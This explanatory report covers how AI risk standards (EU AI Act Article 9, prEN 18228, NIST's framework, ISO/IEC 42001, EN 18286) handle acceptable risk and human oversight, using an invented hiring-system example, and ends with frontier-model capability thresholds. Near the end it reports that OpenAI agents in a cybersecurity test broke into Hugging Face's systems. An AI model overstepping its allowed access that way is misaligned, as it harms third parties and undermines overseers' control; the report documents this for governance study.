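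### Disclosure as an alternative

*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes that standards prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use can make informed decisions about what fairness requires. Standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer the hard questions themselves, but if they write down only what everyone already agrees on, developers or users end up deciding. Under the proposal, the software company would have to publish all four rows of the table, and applicants, unions and the supermarket chain could then argue over which version to use.

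In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer groups ANEC and BEUC called on the EU to amend its standardisation regulation and divide the roles more clearly, arguing that the present system is poorly equipped for the risks of AI. The Commission began preparing a revision in June 2025.

The drafts for the AI Act seem to adopt only part of the disclosure idea. Under Article 15, providers will have to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, so the supermarket chain would receive them but a rejected applicant would not.

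## Acceptable risk: what a product-safety standard makes a provider do

Deciding how many wrongful rejections are too many is a value judgment, as is deciding who should suffer them. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the residual risk, the risk that remains after these measures, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

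The draft standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It sets out a process that a provider follows from first describing the product until after selling it. The text can still change. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's request expires. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 11 November and charged at least €173.40 for the draft.

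### A method from medical devices

The draft standard prEN 18228 builds on established principles of product safety and most closely resembles ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Both follow nearly the same sequence: analysis, evaluation, control, overall residual risk, review, and the collection of information after sale. The draft copies ISO 14971's definition of the risk management file, the set of records that the whole process produces. It also copies the sentence that matters most for this subject, changing "manufacturers" to "providers". Under that sentence, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

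JTC 21 expanded the risks a provider has to manage to include risks to fundamental rights. It also added a full clause on testing and about four pages on how a provider sets its criteria, which ISO 14971 treats more briefly.

Unlike ISO 14971, prEN 18228 has no clause titled "benefit-risk analysis". Under ISO 14971, a device maker that cannot practicably reduce an unacceptable risk any further may still try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. A provider following prEN 18228 might still weigh benefits when it sets its criteria. There is good reason to be wary of that argument outside medicine, because a patient who accepts a risky implant usually also gets the benefit, whereas when a supermarket chain speeds up its hiring, the chain benefits and the rejected applicant bears the risk.

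### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment. For the AI Act, it must also include damage to fundamental rights. A loose balcony railing is a hazard, someone leaning on it is in a hazardous situation, and a broken leg from the fall is the harm.

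CEN-CENELEC place a "risk scenario" between the hazard and the hazardous situation, where ISO 14971 has a sequence of events. The four terms might apply to the hiring example as follows.

| Term | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The system has learned to mark applicants down for career gaps. |
| Risk scenario | A qualified mother applies after five years at home, and the system marks her "reject". |
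| Hazardous situation | Her application is in the pile of 800 rejections, and a letter will go out unless the recruiter steps in. |
| Harm | She loses a chance at a job, and the reason amounts to discrimination. |

ISO 14971 suggests splitting the probability of harm into two parts: the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. In the invented month described earlier, 40 of the 800 applicants marked "reject", or 5 per cent, deserved to advance. The recruiter advanced two of them, and the other 38, or 95 per cent, received wrongful rejection letters. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.75 per cent, the probability that a given "reject" mark did lasting harm. A better model would lower the first percentage, and better oversight would lower the second.

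### From intended purpose to monitoring after sale

The analysis starts with the intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The software company might write that its system ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs and that a recruiter reads every rejected application.

The provider then has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but can result from predictable human behaviour. CEN-CENELEC add that such misuse can be unintentional and that the behaviour of all types of users counts. A recruiter who confirms 800 rejections in one click during the December rush seems to fit this definition. If so, the software company has to include careless oversight in its own risk analysis and cannot treat it as purely the customer's fault.

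After identifying the hazards, the provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. It should set these criteria beforehand, because a company that already knows its error rate will be tempted to choose a limit just above it. Article 9 likewise requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. Some tests can take place under real conditions, for example at a supermarket that agrees to try the system, and the applicants involved may have to consent.

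After taking measures to reduce the risks, the provider evaluates what remains of each one, and then the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up. The system might wrongly reject a few mothers, a few older people and a few applicants with foreign diplomas each month, and each number might look tolerable alone. If the overall residual risk is not acceptable, the provider is not allowed to sell the system, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE. Otherwise, the provider describes the residual risks in the instructions for use.

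After the sale, the provider collects information from the product's use, reviews it and acts on it. For the ranking system, this would have to include rereading a sample of rejected applications, because the logs do not record the errors that recruiters overlook.

### Safer design first

VDE describes a fixed order for reducing risk under the new standard: inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. For example, designing a machine without an exposed blade protects everyone, a guard protects people only while it stays in place, and a warning label protects only those who read it.

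For the ranking system, safer design could mean retraining the model so that career gaps no longer lower an applicant's score. Deleting the field for career gaps would probably not be enough, because the model could infer them from employment dates. A protective measure could be an automatic check that holds back any rejection of an applicant who meets every listed requirement. Information and training would include telling recruiters which kinds of applicants the system tends to rank incorrectly.

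At least the priority of design over the other measures seems to come from Article 9 itself, although according to VDE the article sets no priority and the order comes from the standard. The article does not call its list a ranking, but it first requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible". Mitigation and control measures then address the risks that "cannot be eliminated", and information and, where appropriate, training come last. A company that could fix a known flaw through retraining would therefore have trouble defending a decision to leave it for the recruiter to handle.

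Human oversight spans more than one level of this order. The screen that shows the main factors behind a mark, and the button that changes it, are protective measures in the product. The recruiter's judgement is outside the product and depends on instructions, training and the time that the supermarket chain allows, so much of what people expect from oversight belongs at the bottom of the order. Article 14 of the Act is consistent with this view, since it directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements. A provider may be tempted to reverse the order, because an extra reviewer costs the provider little when the customer pays the salary.

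Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect the deployer to have. A software company that knows its customers hire temporary staff to screen applications cannot assume that experts will use its product.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The main reason not to fix an acceptable level of risk is that no single error rate suits every use. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want each sector's standards to set the thresholds. They suggest that general standards include "hooks" to which sector standards can attach their own targets. In their example, a sector standard for a medical triage tool could set the minimum share of sick people that the tool must recognise. For new kinds of AI, the figures needed to set a target may not exist yet, so Bisconti and Galisai propose releasing these systems in stages, with monitoring, until there is enough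 experience to set one.

This division of labour works only if someone writes the sector standards. The Commission's request includes no standard for hiring, so until one appears, the software company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk.

Medical devices are an imperfect precedent. ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk, but an outside body usually examines the result before sale for all except the lowest-risk devices. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own conformity, so nobody outside the company has to see its risk limit before the system is used on applicants. Two companies could follow the same process correctly and set limits of 10 and 100 wrongful rejections a year for otherwise identical products.

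This worry also arises with machinery. *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation* (slides, April 2026) describes French objections to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety. France considered "tolerable risk" too vague and subjective unless the standard linked it clearly to residual risk. Otherwise, manufacturers might take it as permission to accept risks they could have reduced. Such vagueness leaves more room for abuse in AI, where nobody agrees on how to measure the harm, than in machinery, where engineers have studied crushing and cutting injuries for over a century.

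EU rail law shows that legislators can set numerical limits on risk. *Risk acceptance criteria*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines such criteria as the basis for deciding that a risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. The 2015 regulation behind that entry also sets design targets. A technical failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths may occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. However, rail engineers agree on what counts as a disaster and have long records of component failures. Hiring lacks both that agreement and those records, so a legislator who set a number for it today would largely be guessing.

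A third option is to regulate when a provider may stop reducing the risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's "acceptable residual risk" to the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the British version, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. Fraser (2023), a legal researcher who studied earlier drafts of the Act, similarly argued that a duty to make risks acceptable has to be qualified by what is reasonable in all the circumstances.

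ALARP would usefully require the software company to explain why it had not carried out a cheap redesign, even if its error rate was already below its own limit. But the company would also have to decide what a lost chance at a job is worth, and an employer, an applicant and a court might give very different answers. Some such judgement is unavoidable. The draft's process at least requires the company to write it down, and the Act allows authorities to challenge it, though usually only after the product is on sale.

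### Probability, severity and rights

Combining probability and severity works fairly well for physical injuries. Engineers can count burns, rank them from blisters to fatal burns and compare two designs. How to do this for fundamental rights is much less clear. CEN-CENELEC address the subject in Annex C, which covers differences in how the law protects various rights and how to set criteria for "interferences" with them. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

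"Interference" is a term from human rights law. A court first asks whether a measure interferes with a right, and then whether the interference is justified, for example because the measure pursues a legitimate aim proportionately. Interference with a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can never be justified. Probability plays little part in this reasoning. An employer that rejects one woman because she is a mother has discriminated against her, even if it treated the previous 99 mothers fairly.

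Anita Prinzie raised the problem in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a thread on the forum of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards. She explained that many established methods exist for setting acceptable residual risks to health and safety, but that such methods are lacking for fundamental rights. Her example was a student whom an AI system wrongly keeps out of a course. Benefits elsewhere typically cannot make up for infringing that student's right to education. She asked other users to suggest methods. The only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving the people affected, but it gave no method for setting an acceptable level of risk. One forum thread is weak evidence about a whole field, although the question was basic.

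The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the draft repeats, also treats rights differently. Harm to a person's health or to property counts only if it is serious, while any infringement of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts.

Numbers are still useful for finding interferences that no single applicant would notice, but they are difficult to turn into a criterion. Suppose the software company accepts up to 40 wrongful rejections a month. Both versions of the system compared earlier would pass, although one wrongly rejects deserving mothers three times as often as other deserving applicants. The company could catch this with a second criterion that limited the gap between the two groups, but it would still have to justify the gap it allowed, and it could not do so by citing a low probability.

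### Numerical targets in functional safety

Engineers in other fields do set numerical targets for safeguards. Functional safety deals with the parts of a system that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as a valve that shuts when a tank is about to overflow. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. The levels for functions that have to act no more than once a year are as follows.

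| Level | Average chance of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Under IEC 61508, too, the company or its regulator first decides how often a tank may overflow, then compares that limit with how often it would be expected to overflow without the safety valve. If the tank would overflow once a year and the limit is once in 500 years, the valve needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which calls for safety integrity level 2. The advantage over a purely procedural standard is that the valve has a measurable target, and an inspector can check whether the evidence shows that the valve meets it.

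The method is hard to transfer to AI. Calculated failure rates mainly apply to hardware that wears out at random. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods for it instead. Trained models are harder still, because their developers usually cannot trace a wrong answer to a particular line of code. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technologies by how far existing functional safety methods can cover them, and finds no adequate set of methods for some. ISO and IEC have also worked on a more demanding series, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

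When process engineers add up the safeguards at a chemical plant, they also commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. This is a cautious convention, and some guidance allows more credit for a simple, well-practised response, but only under strict conditions. Even the tenfold credit normally requires a clear alarm, a known action, enough time to take it and independence from whatever caused the problem. The recruiter has no alarm or other signal to show her which 40 of the 800 applications are wrong.

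### A calculation with successive safeguards

Suppose that, without any safeguards, the ranking system would wrongly reject 1,000 deserving applicants a year across all its customers (this and the other numbers in the calculation are invented). The software company redesigns the model and removes half of the errors, leaving 500. An automatic check catches 80 per cent of those, leaving 100. The company then assumes that human reviewers catch 90 per cent of the remainder and records the result in its risk management file:

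1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 wrongful rejections a year

The assumption about the reviewers credits them with the same tenfold reduction in risk as the trained operator with an alarm. If they catch only half of the errors that reach them, 50 deserving applicants a year receive rejection letters, five times the documented risk. If the company's limit was 20 a year, it would judge the system fit for sale based on a detection rate that nobody measured, even though the system actually exceeds the limit by 30.

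The reviewers' measured detection rate can be misleading if the company measures it on the wrong cases. Multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates assumes that the reviewers are as likely to find an error that the check missed as any other. Suppose that, in a trial without the check, they read all 500 wrongful rejections and find 90 per cent, missing 50. If the check catches its usual 80 per cent of those 50, only 10 remain. But if the check and the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, all 50 may be among the 100 that the check misses, and all 50 remain.

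| Reviewers' detection rate on all 500 errors | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if misses overlap completely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |

A reviewer who catches half of all errors adds nothing if the automatic check already catches those same errors. If reviewers were especially good at catching the errors that the check misses, fewer errors would remain than multiplying the two miss rates predicts.

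Functional safety engineers call this problem common cause failure, and they give less risk-reduction credit to safeguards that can fail together. In hiring, it could easily arise if the automatic check and the recruiter both treated a long career gap as a warning sign, or if the recruiter read only a summary written by the ranking system. The remaining errors would then fall mostly on the same group. To claim a tenfold reduction, the company would have to test its recruiters on wrongful rejections that the automatic check had missed, and count separately how many of the applicants the recruiters also missed were mothers.

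## Management systems: what NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 require

Recruiters who do well in such a test in March may miss far more errors in December, after the software company has retrained its model and the supermarket chain has hired temporary staff. A management system should ensure that someone at the software company repeats the test, notices the worse result and has the authority to hold back the next version. Its requirements apply to the organisation and affect the product only indirectly.

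Management system standards follow a cycle of plan, do, check and improve. Suppose the software company plans for recruiters to catch 80 per cent of wrongful rejections and makes a manager responsible for that target. It then builds the screen and writes the training material. When it checks the results, it finds that recruiters are catching only half. The manager discovers that the screen hides applicants' earlier jobs and has it redesigned, and the company plans the next round of tests. The cycle gives the company a reason to keep looking for problems, but it does not determine whether 80 per cent was a good target.

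### NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the least formal of the main documents that apply the management-system approach to AI. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions.

| Function | Work | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | The board makes one executive answerable for wrongful rejections. |
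| Map | Understand a system's purpose, its setting and whom it could affect | Staff identify mothers with career gaps as a group at risk. |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Testers compare error rates for mothers and other applicants. |
| Manage | Decide which risks to treat first, respond and keep monitoring | The company retrains the model or withdraws it. |

NIST breaks each function into outcomes, which describe what an organisation should achieve but not how. The govern function alone has 19 detailed outcomes. Organisations can adopt all or only some of the outcomes, and NIST says they are not a checklist.

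One outcome in the measure function is that the organisation has shown its system to be safe, with a residual risk no higher than its risk tolerance. However, the organisation sets that tolerance itself under the map function, much as a provider sets its own criteria under the draft European standard on risk management. Another outcome is that the organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure, which is more demanding than it looks. For example, a software company following this would have to record that nobody rereads the rejected applications.

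Organisations can adapt the framework to a particular use by writing a profile. The framework's full text, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, gives a hiring profile as an example. The software company could describe its present practice in a "current profile" and its goals in a "target profile", then plan how to close the gap. NIST prescribes no template, but it publishes its own profiles, including the July 2024 generative AI profile that the Texas law names.

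GOVERN 3.2 is one of two outcomes in NIST's framework that deal directly with human oversight. It calls for policies and procedures that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" and for "oversight of AI systems". A human-AI configuration is a way of dividing work between people and a system, from fully manual to fully autonomous. NIST accepts that some systems may need no oversight, such as models that improve video compression.

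Under MAP 3.5, processes for human oversight should be "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's own policies. Appointing a recruiter and writing down her duties would not be enough, because the processes should also be assessed. But NIST does not specify what the assessment must measure. Either reading and approving the procedure or counting how many wrongful rejections the recruiter catches might count as an assessment.

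### The delayed revision and NIST's work in 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

The order may affect GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on human oversight, even though it does not mention oversight, because NIST placed that outcome in a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST will probably have to rewrite the category's heading. It could easily move the outcome elsewhere, but companies that cite it by number in contracts or policies would then have to update those documents. If NIST deleted the whole category, the oversight outcome would be deleted too.

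Meanwhile, NIST has worked on additions to the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It also scheduled a workshop in January on the preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which builds on its separate cybersecurity framework.

Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a project from July 2026, will use exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. The project tests the models themselves, whereas NIST's framework deals with how organisations manage them.

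### ISO/IEC 42001: requirements, controls and reasons

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, unlike NIST's framework. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so both the software company and the supermarket chain could seek certification. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, use the same clause numbers and titles, so companies can combine the standards in one management system.

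Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must also set criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess and treat risks, carry out internal audits and correct failures. As in NIST's framework, the organisation chooses the criteria itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, a formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. This partly answers the criticism that the standard's definition of risk puts the organisation first. A certified software company must examine what happens to rejected applicants as well as its own legal costs, but the standard does not specify how much weight to give those applicants' interests.

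Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. They cover subjects such as policies, resources, data, the system's life cycle, responsible use and relations with suppliers. The standard notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

An organisation does not have to adopt every control in Annex A, and it can add its own. In a document called the statement of applicability, it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it includes or leaves out. The software company's statement might contain these invented entries:

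| Control | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters can change any mark before letters go out | Included | The model wrongly rejects some deserving applicants. |
| A second recruiter rereads a sample of rejections | Excluded | The first recruiter already reads every rejected application. |

The reason for the exclusion is weak, since a second reading can catch errors the first recruiter may have missed. A good auditor would question that reason, but an auditor who only checked that the company had given one would find nothing missing.

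Two related documents give guidance on parts of this work. ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to manage risk in organisations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out and document an AI system impact assessment.

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. The document now carries the label "EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026", which means that national standards bodies in Europe have to adopt it. Following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, although buyers could easily mistake the label for recognition under the Act.

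### EN 18286 and the meaning of "quality"

The open enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), shows the standard's approach to quality management, though the published clauses may differ in detail.

The scope changed slightly before publication. According to CEN's catalogue, the final scope focuses on organisations that supply high-risk systems and no longer lists "improvement" among its subjects. The duty to improve probably remains, since *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a summary of the published standard from the British standards body BSI, still includes it.

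The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". In ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. If a supermarket chain wanted the ranking system to process applications faster, that would be relevant to quality under ISO 9001, but under the draft only if a law required it.

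EN 18286 also drops the words "degree of" from the ISO definition of quality it started with. This makes sense for a standard that supports a law, because a product either meets a legal requirement or does not, while quality in the usual sense is a matter of degree. It also means that a company can achieve full "quality" without using a safer design it knows about, if the law does not require that design.

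#### From legal requirement to test

The draft requires the provider to write a strategy for regulatory compliance. For each applicable essential requirement, the provider chooses a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that uses a method it developed after studying the product's risks.

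Top management must then assign responsibility for the work. A specific role must oversee the risk management system and the approval of measures to control risk. The company can outsource tasks but remains responsible for them.

The provider must next turn the legal requirements into features that engineers can build. For each AI system, it must write requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate, including requirements for human oversight. Verification means checking that the system meets its specifications, while validation means checking that those specifications are adequate for the system's purpose. If the specification calls for a button that changes a mark, a tester can verify the button by pressing it. Validation would require checking whether the button and the rest of the screen together let recruiters do the job described in the instructions.

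For both kinds of check, the provider must prepare test procedures with numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for accepting the results. It must complete validation before selling the system. A company that follows the draft therefore has to test its product as well as complete paperwork, although it still chooses many of the limits itself.

The draft also recommends that providers consider consulting people whose rights the system could affect. An example describes consultation with workers and their representatives as "essential" when a company develops an AI system for recruitment. But the clause itself uses "should", so the company could skip the consultation and still claim conformity.

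#### Suppliers and monitoring after sale

Many providers build on models they did not train. If the ranking system relies on a language model from a larger developer, the software company must set criteria for selecting that supplier, monitor its performance and check that the model meets the applicable requirements. It must also ensure that supplied components "remain within the control of its quality management system". This could be difficult for a small company whose supplier updates the model without warning. The company can at least retest the ranking system after each update, and the draft requires it to review unintended changes as well as planned ones.

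From the day the system goes on sale until nobody uses it any more, the provider has to monitor whether its measures against risk work, using feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people. If it cannot detect problems without the customer's help, it has to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where these are necessary to reduce risk. The software company would probably need the supermarket chain's help, since the chain holds the applications and knows what its recruiters decided.

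The provider must also have procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The draft sets deadlines of two days for incidents that involve critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Evidence that the ranking system unlawfully discriminates against mothers could fall under the 15-day deadline.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption

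The draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most headings, including leadership, planning, support and performance evaluation, have a counterpart, but "Strategy for regulatory compliance" has none. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to identify the legal requirements relevant to their work, but it has no clause requiring a provider to go through the Act's essential requirements and show how it meets each one.

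Clauses with similar headings can also impose different duties. EN 18286 explains in notes that its clauses on policy and objectives are adapted from ISO/IEC 42001 but based on different criteria because of its regulatory purpose. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of its work on training, record-keeping and correcting failures, but it would have to review its objectives and risk criteria and add the compliance strategy.

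ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, so the certificate would not create the presumption of conformity even if the two texts matched line by line.

Annex ZA of the draft EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to most of Article 17, to the first sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation, and to Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The claimed coverage of the risk management part of Article 17 depends on the provider using a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

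### One oversight goal in three documents

Suppose the software company wants to ensure that a competent person can reject the system's ranking and change an applicant's mark. The document it follows determines what it has to produce.

| Document | What the company has to produce | What it may still leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's framework | Nothing, because use is voluntary. If it adopts the relevant outcomes: an oversight policy, an assessed and documented oversight process, and a means of override. | Any outcome it chooses not to adopt |
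| ISO/IEC 42001 | A risk assessment, an impact assessment, a statement of applicability and evidence of staff competence | The power to change marks, if it can justify the omission under its own risk criteria and no law requires that power |
| EN 18286 (2025 draft) | A verifiable oversight requirement, test procedures with acceptance criteria, test results and instructions for use | A target for the share of wrong marks that recruiters catch |

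NIST's framework has the most explicit outcomes on human oversight. Besides GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5, it calls for a process to define and assess operators' proficiency, and for monitoring plans that include appeal and override. The software company would break no rule by ignoring all of these, but it might have a harder time showing a Texas court that it substantially complied with the framework.

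Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to explain its decisions. An auditor could ask why it considers an override unnecessary, or how it knows that its staff are competent. The draft of EN 18286 applies more directly to the product, because the company must turn oversight into a testable requirement. An invented example is "After the standard training, at least 19 of 20 test recruiters can open an application, change its mark and record a reason within two minutes."

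That requirement would be verifiable, but meeting it would show only that recruiters can operate the screen. They might all change the mark when told to, yet never notice an applicant who deserved a better one. To learn whether recruiters recognise bad rankings, the company would have to write a more demanding requirement. The separate European standard on human oversight, still in development, may or may not require this.

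The competence clause in the draft of EN 18286 does not cover the recruiter, because it applies to people working under the provider's control and she works for the supermarket chain. The software company can describe the skills she needs in the instructions for use, but it cannot make the chain train her. If the chain had its own management system under ISO/IEC 42001, its auditors could ask for evidence of her competence, which a certificate held by the software company would not provide.

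### Can a good process produce an unsafe product?

The main objection to management systems is that a company can document its work well and still sell an unsafe product. ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Suppose the software company planned for recruiters to catch 30 per cent of wrongful rejections, and they caught 35 per cent. Its oversight would be effective by this definition, even though recruiters missed nearly two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

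The draft of EN 18286 uses the same definition but adds a stricter test. Under this test, a quality management system is effective only when both it and the company's AI systems align with the applicable requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. An auditor could therefore treat a harmful product as evidence against the management system. The auditor would still have to decide whether catching 35 per cent of the errors protects applicants' rights, as the draft gives no figure.

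Defenders can reply that process evidence is available before anyone suffers harm. Before any employer uses a hiring system, an inspector can check whether the company tested it on applicants with career gaps and who approved the results, even though there are no wrongful rejections to count yet. CEN-CENELEC make a related argument that EN 18286 translates legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

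This is a good reason to inspect processes, but not a reason to skip testing the product. Before the first sale, the company could run its system on last year's applications and compare the results with experienced recruiters' judgments of the same files. Such a test provides more evidence about the product than a policy on testing does. The policy becomes more valuable later, when the company updates the model every few weeks and each update makes the old test results less reliable. A management system that requires new tests after every important change addresses this risk.

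Whether organisations that use these documents have safer AI systems is a separate, empirical question. When NIST published its framework, it said that future work would evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It listed nine benefits it expected for users, such as better processes, greater awareness of risks and more capacity for testing, but none was a measured reduction in harm. NIST also warned that using the framework would not by itself create the incentives and accountability that good risk management needs.

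Comparing certified with uncertified companies would not show whether certification makes products safer, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates and their products could be safer anyway. A more informative study would test the same companies' products before and after they adopted a management system, using the same set of applications each time, and compare any improvement with that of similar companies that had not adopted one.

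## Risk thresholds for the most capable models

A before-and-after study of this kind would work for the ranking system because the system performs a single task, which experienced recruiters can also do for comparison. The language model inside it may have thousands of uses, and its developer may also sell it to people who write software, ask medical questions or look for security flaws.

The product-safety method is poorly suited to the most capable general-purpose models. It starts from a product's intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. It then requires estimating how likely each harm is, but the gravest harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have no accident record. The method also depends on manufacturers knowing what their product can do, whereas developers of large models discover many abilities only by testing after training, and users may find others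 once they connect a model to new tools.

Developers of the most capable models therefore use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, specified in advance, that would make severe harm more likely if a model had it. The developer also decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need, and commits not to proceed without them. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses similarly set the level of containment according to the nature of the virus, before anyone has fallen ill. The developer still has to judge what risk is acceptable, but now does so by judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

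### One threshold, from wording to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The newer document has three tiers for cyberattacks, and a model reaches the highest if it meets either of two conditions:

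- Using tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

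No single test can measure whether a model could break into "many" critical systems, so OpenAI uses simpler tests as proxies and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. Experts may then try out the model, and the company makes an overall judgment. It treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools or instructions might bring out more. It has also treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

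OpenAI did so with a model called Astra in August 2026, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The main steps were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion | Its decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level. | Pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It needed stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. | Keep its largest planned training run on hold |
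| 28 August | Its new safety and security requirements were in place. | Restart a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient. | Prepare a release with limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | The model was ready. | Release it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had another reason for the delays besides the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown, which included a two-week pause in some training.

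OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the September conclusion. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

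One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but another company could have placed the model below the threshold based on the same results.

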